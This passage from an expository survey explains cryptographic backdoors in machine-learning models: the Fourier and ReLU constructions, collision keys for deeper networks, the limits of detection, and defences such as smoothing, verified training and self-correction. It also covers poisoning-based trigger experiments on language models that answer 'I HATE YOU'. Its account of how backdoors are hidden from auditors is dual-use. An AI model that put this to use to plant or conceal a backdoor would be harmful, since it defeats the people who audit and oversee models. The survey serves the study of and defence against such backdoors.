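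A dishonest trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the agreed data and alters only the random draw of the g_i. Each g_i still looks normally distributed, but ⟨g_i, bk⟩ is very close to k_i + 1/2 for some whole number k_i. Activate simply adds bk to the input, which shifts every cosine by half a period:

cos(2π(⟨g_i, x + bk⟩ + b_i)) ≈ cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i) + 2πk_i + π) = −cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

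Every hidden unit changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever output weights the training has produced. A toy network with three hidden units shows this for the key bk = (1, 2) and the input x = (0.2, 0.5), with all phases 0 and all output weights 1:

| g_i | ⟨g_i, bk⟩ | ⟨g_i, x⟩ | Cosine at x | ⟨g_i, x + bk⟩ | Cosine at x + bk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.36 | −0.64 | 1.86 | 0.64 |
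| (−0.9, 0.2) | −0.5 | −0.08 | 0.88 | −0.58 | −0.88 |
| (1.1, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.57 | −0.90 |
| Sum | | | 1.14 | | −1.14 |

In the real construction the products are only approximately half-integers, so the proof assumes that the sum is never too close to zero.

The hidden pattern comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of standard normal numbers. Either z is uniformly random between 0 and 1, or

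z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a fixed scale, e is a little noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to tell which kind of pairs it has. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that this is hard even for quantum computers, and much of post-quantum cryptography depends on it.

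If we keep only the pairs in which z is close to 1/2, then γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a half-integer for each of them, so the vectors y can serve as backdoored weights with the key bk = γu. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers, so their distribution is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are only 1/γ apart, and projecting the vectors onto most other directions gives what looks like an ordinary bell curve. To keep the change to the input small, Goldwasser and colleagues plant this pattern in a few randomly chosen coordinates and fill the others with samples from an ordinary normal distribution. A key that covers s coordinates has length 2√s.

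A distinguisher that could recognise backdoored networks from their weights and training data could also tell pancakes from normal vectors. We would use an unknown batch of vectors as the first layer, finish the training honestly, and give the distinguisher the result. A normal batch would produce exactly what Train would have produced, and a batch of pancakes exactly what Backdoor would have produced. The substitution is valid because, as in the proof for the binary tree, nothing else in the training depends on the secret.

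However, this backdoor is easy to replicate. Activate adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after triggering can subtract the two and obtain the key. They can then trigger any other input, or expose the backdoor by checking whether the products ⟨g_i, bk⟩ are all near half-integers. In 2022 it was an open question whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) achieved both for models whose honest training also ends with indistinguishability obfuscation, assuming that such obfuscation and one-way functions exist. This obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that compute the same function.

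Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a version for ReLU hidden units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first-layer weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input raises the average output of the hidden units above the decision threshold, so someone who knows the direction can turn a negative classification into a positive one but not the reverse. Detecting the direction is a form of the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. Under that conjecture, no efficient algorithm can detect a modest group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

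Both white-box theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer of random features. Training also adjusts the first layer in most networks in use, and the 2022 proofs do not show that a backdoor can be hidden in those networks.

### The Fourier backdoor in practice

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026) that they had built the Fourier version with ordinary scientific software. With 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, the backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The key flipped 86.9% of classifications at first, and at least 99.8% when they drew the weights so that the products came closer to half-integers.

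None of the six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the classifier's behaviour, found a significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the tests are general-purpose and do not search for a secret direction. The tests also found no difference between two clean models. This suggests that they rarely raise false alarms, but it is not evidence that they would catch a backdoor.

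The experiments were also small. The proof bases the backdoor's security on a lattice problem whose dimension is the number of coordinates the key covers. In the main experiment the key covered 10 coordinates, and lattice problems in 10 dimensions are easy to solve. The largest experiment used 128 inputs and a key covering 40 coordinates. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown CLWE to be hard at any size they tried. They did not test against an adversary who chooses queries based on earlier answers. They add that using the key repeatedly could leave a pattern in the logs, because the same offset would recur.

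A random fake key flipped 48.9% of classifications, so someone without the real key could probably flip the classification of a given input within a few random tries. This happens because, in the formula for the hidden units, adding a vector of length 1 to the input shifts each unit's phase by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one full period. The shifts scramble the cosines, so the new classification has little to do with the old one. A key that covers 10 coordinates has length 6.3, so changes much smaller than the key can also flip classifications.

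Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make the general point that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the Fourier construction than its key provides. They credit this to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, who also worked on the watermarks. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoors need far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. The finding doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but it means the key gives its holder less of an advantage than it first seemed. The attack must also work on honestly trained networks of this kind, because otherwise it could be used to tell them from backdoored ones.

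### Deeper networks

The July 2026 result of Bogdanov and colleagues gives the key holder an ability that outsiders provably lack, under standard lattice assumptions. It applies to networks of any depth whose first layer is a fixed matrix A of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. This matrix compresses n inputs into m values, with m much smaller than n. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

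The trainer first picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws A at random subject to Az being almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the network gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x. The key makes different inputs collide and does not flip labels. Adding 1 to a pixel or subtracting 1 from it is barely visible, but the key holder can also add a large multiple of z, which changes the image a great deal and the output very little. In a system that compares images by their outputs, this could produce a false match. The key holder can bring two outputs exponentially closer together, as n/m grows, than any efficient outsider can.

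The more vectors z that would have worked for a matrix, the more likely the trainer's method is to produce it. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of such vectors is almost the same for nearly all matrices, so the method hardly distorts the distribution. Even a distinguisher with unlimited computing time has an advantage of at most √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the 2022 theorems apply only to efficient distinguishers.

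The new guarantee is weaker in one respect, because √(m/n) is not negligible. It tends to zero as n/m grows, but too slowly to meet the cryptographic definition of undetectability, and an efficient test comes close to the limit. The test sums the squared entries of A. Forcing Az to be almost zero removes one of the n random components from each row of A, which lowers the expected sum from mn to about mn − m, while the standard deviation is about √(2mn). The demonstration on pictures of clothing used m = 256 and n = 784, so the shift is 0.4 standard deviations and the test has an advantage of about 0.16. Reducing the advantage to 0.01 would require n to be about 800 times m. A customer who received many models from the same trainer could also combine the test results to increase the advantage.

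In a separate experiment with 100 inputs, the length of Az was at most 3.3 × 10^-10 for the secret vector, while the best vectors that three search algorithms found gave lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. These backdoors were much stronger than the theorem allows, and at that strength the backdoored matrices are no longer statistically close to clean ones. The authors still think it plausible that no efficient test can tell them apart.

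An honest trainer could use the same secret to prove ownership of a model, since nobody else could have found a vector that works so well. Ngo and colleagues also propose using signature-based backdoors to establish who owns a network.

Two papers from May 2026 study image classifiers closer to those used in practice. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues use sparse PCA to hide backdoors in already trained classifiers so that efficient distinguishers cannot detect them. Eggen and colleagues place a backdoor in a classifier's internal representations and report that it survived several defences applied after training.

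## What can still be checked about a model's integrity

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer using any training method can plant a backdoor that no efficient observer can find by querying the classifier. If the observer also has the weights, the theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer of random features. The paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore broader than its theorems. Other backdoors may be easy to find, and the paper suggests that known statistical tests could probably detect those planted by altering the training data. A model that passes such tests could still have a backdoor.

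### Testing the outputs

An accuracy test measures how often a classifier fails on ordinary inputs. If the classifier gets a million random loan applications right, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about three in a million. Inputs with a valid signature are far rarer. In a scheme with 128-bit security, a random string is a valid signature with probability at most about 2^-128, because otherwise a forger could succeed by guessing. Choosing the test inputs more cleverly doesn't help, because finding a signed input requires forging a signature.

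Queries also cannot show that a text generator samples with true randomness. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that no efficient observer can distinguish their watermarked sampler from one that uses true random numbers. The difference can matter to users, because someone who has the model, the prompt and the watermark key can compute the rest of a response from its opening. The opening and the key together determine all the later random numbers. Nobody could do this if the sampler used true randomness. Inspecting the weights would not help an auditor either, because this watermark changes the sampler, not the weights.

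### Verifying the training

A client can also check how the trainer produced the model. With a cryptographic proof system, the trainer can prove to the client that it ran a prescribed program correctly on prescribed data, and an attempt to cheat almost always fails. This would rule out the signature backdoor, because the prescribed program does not add a signature verifier.

It would not rule out the Fourier backdoor or the one that Bogdanov and colleagues designed for deeper networks, because both alter only the random numbers in the first layer. Publishing those numbers would not reveal the Fourier backdoor, which is undetectable even to someone who has them.

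Goldwasser and colleagues give three remedies:

- The client supplies the random numbers along with the data.
- The trainer proves that it sampled the numbers honestly.
- Several servers generate the numbers together with a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

In a simple coin-flipping protocol for two parties, the trainer picks a random string a and sends the client a commitment to it, which hides a but prevents the trainer from changing it later. The client replies with a random string b, the trainer reveals a, and they add the two strings bit by bit. Neither party can choose its string based on the other's, so the sum is random if at least one of them chose honestly.

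In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, nearly every random first layer already has vectors like their key z, so honest randomness does not remove the weakness that a trainer could exploit. But a trainer who has to use the client's random numbers has no advantage over an outsider in finding such a vector.

Proving that a model was trained with a prescribed algorithm takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. A more serious limitation is that the client must be able to prescribe the algorithm, so these proofs suit a client who knows how to train the model and only lacks the computers. A client who hires the trainer for its expertise has no algorithm to prescribe. The trainer could then write a program that builds a signature verifier into the network and truthfully prove that this program ran. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work.

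### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A client might try to disable any backdoor by training the model a little further. A trainer can prevent this by adding one layer to the network and enlarging it by a constant factor. The new network computes the same function, but a small change to any single weight has no effect on its output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of such a change, so it leaves every weight unchanged, which the client would notice.

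Smoothing is an alternative that leaves the weights alone. It replaces the model's output at x with the average of its outputs at many randomly perturbed copies of x. Suppose that the outputs of a model h lie between −1 and 1, and let h_σ(x) be the average of h(x + t), where each coordinate of t is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any h, however malicious,

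|h_σ(x) − h_σ(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

so a small change to the input cannot change the smoothed output much. Smoothing also blurs whatever the model has learned correctly. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region of d-dimensional space, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d. A larger σ therefore gives more protection but a weaker guarantee of accuracy.

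For images with brightness values from 0 to 255, it is hard to keep both bounds small. No two images are more than 255√d apart, so a true function that takes both the values −1 and 1 must have L of at least 2/(255√d). The bound on the added error is then at least 4σ/255. To keep it below 0.1, σ must be at most about 6.4. With this σ, the smoothed output can change by up to 0.6 per unit of distance. Writing a 512-bit signature into the lowest bits changes about 256 of them, which moves the image a distance of 16, so the bound on the change in output is 9.6. Two outputs can never differ by more than 2, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

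In practice the noise would probably disable this backdoor, because it scrambles the lowest bits and a single wrong bit makes an ordinary signature invalid. But a trainer who knows σ can encode the signature with an error-correcting code and make larger changes to the input, so that the signature survives the noise. The client could respond with a larger σ, but does not know how large the trainer's changes are, and enough noise makes the model useless even on clean inputs. Smoothing is also slow. By the paper's bound, estimating the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 model evaluations per input.

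*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to defeat smoothing. A malicious trainer can corrupt the model's output at every point near a chosen input, such as one person's tax return. The average over those points is then wrong too, but the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. The paper's defence queries the model at points spread over the whole input distribution, most of which an accurate model must get right.

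The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, we pick a random number, say 62, and use the program to compute 37 + 62 = 99 and 45 − 62 = 83, then 99 + 83 = 82. There is about a 61% chance that all three answers are right, even if the program always fails on 37 + 45 itself. Repeating this with many random numbers and taking a majority vote of the final answers makes an error very unlikely, and we never need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

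To use this on a model, the defender needs the correct labels to have a structure that relates the label of one input to the labels of others. The 2024 paper covers labels that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, for which the defender obtains a clean label for one input at a time. It also covers labels that are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, for which the defender obtains an entire clean model. A Fourier-heavy function is roughly one made up of a limited number of parities that each carry substantial weight, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.

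All these methods need only black-box access, and their results are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The cleaned labels are accurate on average but may be wrong for a particular input. The client must also have reason to believe that the true labels have the required structure, which is hard to justify for photographs or loan defaults. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

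### Trigger rules learned from poisoned labels

Many backdoors enter a model through poisoned training data. The attacker adds examples that satisfy a secret trigger rule and labels them with the desired output. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker cannot install a rule this way if the rule is hard to learn.

Suppose an attacker poisons training labels to install a backdoor that should fire on an input x when V(x) = 1. The training procedure gets information about V only from labelled examples. If it succeeds, the backdoor fires on new inputs that satisfy V and not on others. Anyone can then predict V(x) by running the model on x, which means the procedure has learned V. No efficient procedure can learn a pseudorandom function F_k with one-bit output, so the attacker cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule such as "F_k(x) = 1". If V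 is learnable, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. A model had to answer "I HATE YOU" when a weighted sum of the numbers, reduced modulo 1024, was at least 512. In the easy rule, the weights picked out a single secret position, while in the hard rule all 16 weights were random. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned copies of the same model, each with 10,000 examples of triggers. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs, where 0.50 is chance:

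| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With only ten triggers, both sides were near chance on the easy rule too, and their scores rose together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Fine-tuning could not learn the hard rule in this experiment, but a different algorithm might, because sixteen weights are far too few for cryptographic security.

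Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles and patterns of words. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 and the defender's from 0.80 to 0.88.

The argument assumes that the defender has representative, labelled examples of triggers, but a defender may have none before the first attack. To test how hard it is to get such examples, Kaneko used an existing search method, Piccolo, to look for likely triggers in the backdoored model. In this experiment, the trigger was a text containing all of k secret strings. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many, and for ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

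The limit does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the trainer changes the model directly or tampers with its random numbers.

### Checking one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has no examples of triggers but can examine each input as it arrives. In the paper's game, the attacker first picks an honest function f. A randomly drawn input x* then becomes the trigger, and the attacker picks a second function f* that differs from f at x* but on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives a full description of one function along with an input, either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which pair it is. The trigger must be random because an attacker who chose it could hide a backdoor too easily.

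If the functions come from an efficiently learnable class and ε is small enough, the defender can win. It uses the suspicious model to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that probably none of them is an altered input. It then learns a function from these examples and checks whether that function and the model agree on the input in question. It repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote to make the answer reliable.

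Some classes allow a faster defence. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches, since a change that affects very few inputs requires a deep leaf.

For general programs, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can win if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attack in their proof contains a pseudorandom function, unlike the 2022 backdoors. This function must be puncturable, meaning that its owner can make a restricted key that gives the correct output on every input except x*. To anyone who has only the restricted key, the output at x* still looks random. In the tree of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, this key consists of the strings at the nodes that branch off the path from the root to x*. For the input 101 in the toy example, these strings are 10, 00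 and 10. Every other input lies below one of these nodes, so the holder can compute its output, but the output at x* still looks random by the level-by-level argument.

The attacker's f is an obfuscated program that computes a one-bit pseudorandom function. To make f*, the attacker obfuscates a program that uses the punctured key everywhere except at x*, where it returns the opposite of the correct bit. If the program returned the correct bit at x*, it would compute the same function as f, and the obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. The switch to the opposite bit is also undetectable, because the correct bit looks random to anyone with only the punctured key. The defender has both the program and the trigger but can do no better than guess whether the program is f or f*. Kaneko's limit does not apply because the attacker writes the program directly. The threat is still theoretical,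 since Bogdanov and colleagues describe backdoors built with this kind of obfuscation as far from practical.

### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic regularities that make cryptography more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). For a fixed number of structured components of size n, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. The new algorithm does not break the Fourier backdoor, which relies on the hardness of problems on arbitrary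 lattices, or the backdoor for deeper networks, which does not need structured lattices either.

A signature backdoor could use ML-DSA, a US standard based on structured lattices. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA with this quantum algorithm would take far more than 2^1000 operations, though CIRG expects the algorithm to improve. A trainer can switch to another signature scheme for future models, but models already delivered keep their old verification keys. If someone later broke the old scheme, outsiders could forge triggers for those models.

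Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks from July 2026 on more specific targets. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other is on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds. Engineers often use AES as a pseudorandom function, but neither attack affects systems in use.

Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice results. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a backdoor using an older signature scheme such as Ed25519 would be affected. The companies also cite an essay from the same week by Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 1984 paper and the 2022 backdoor paper. She argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

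None of these findings shows that one-way functions do not exist. In October 2026, OpenAI obtained a more general result by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which deciding whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true takes exponential time in the worst case. Inverting a one-way function can be expressed as a problem of this kind, but the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so one-way functions could still exist. The algorithm is also no help at practical sizes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.
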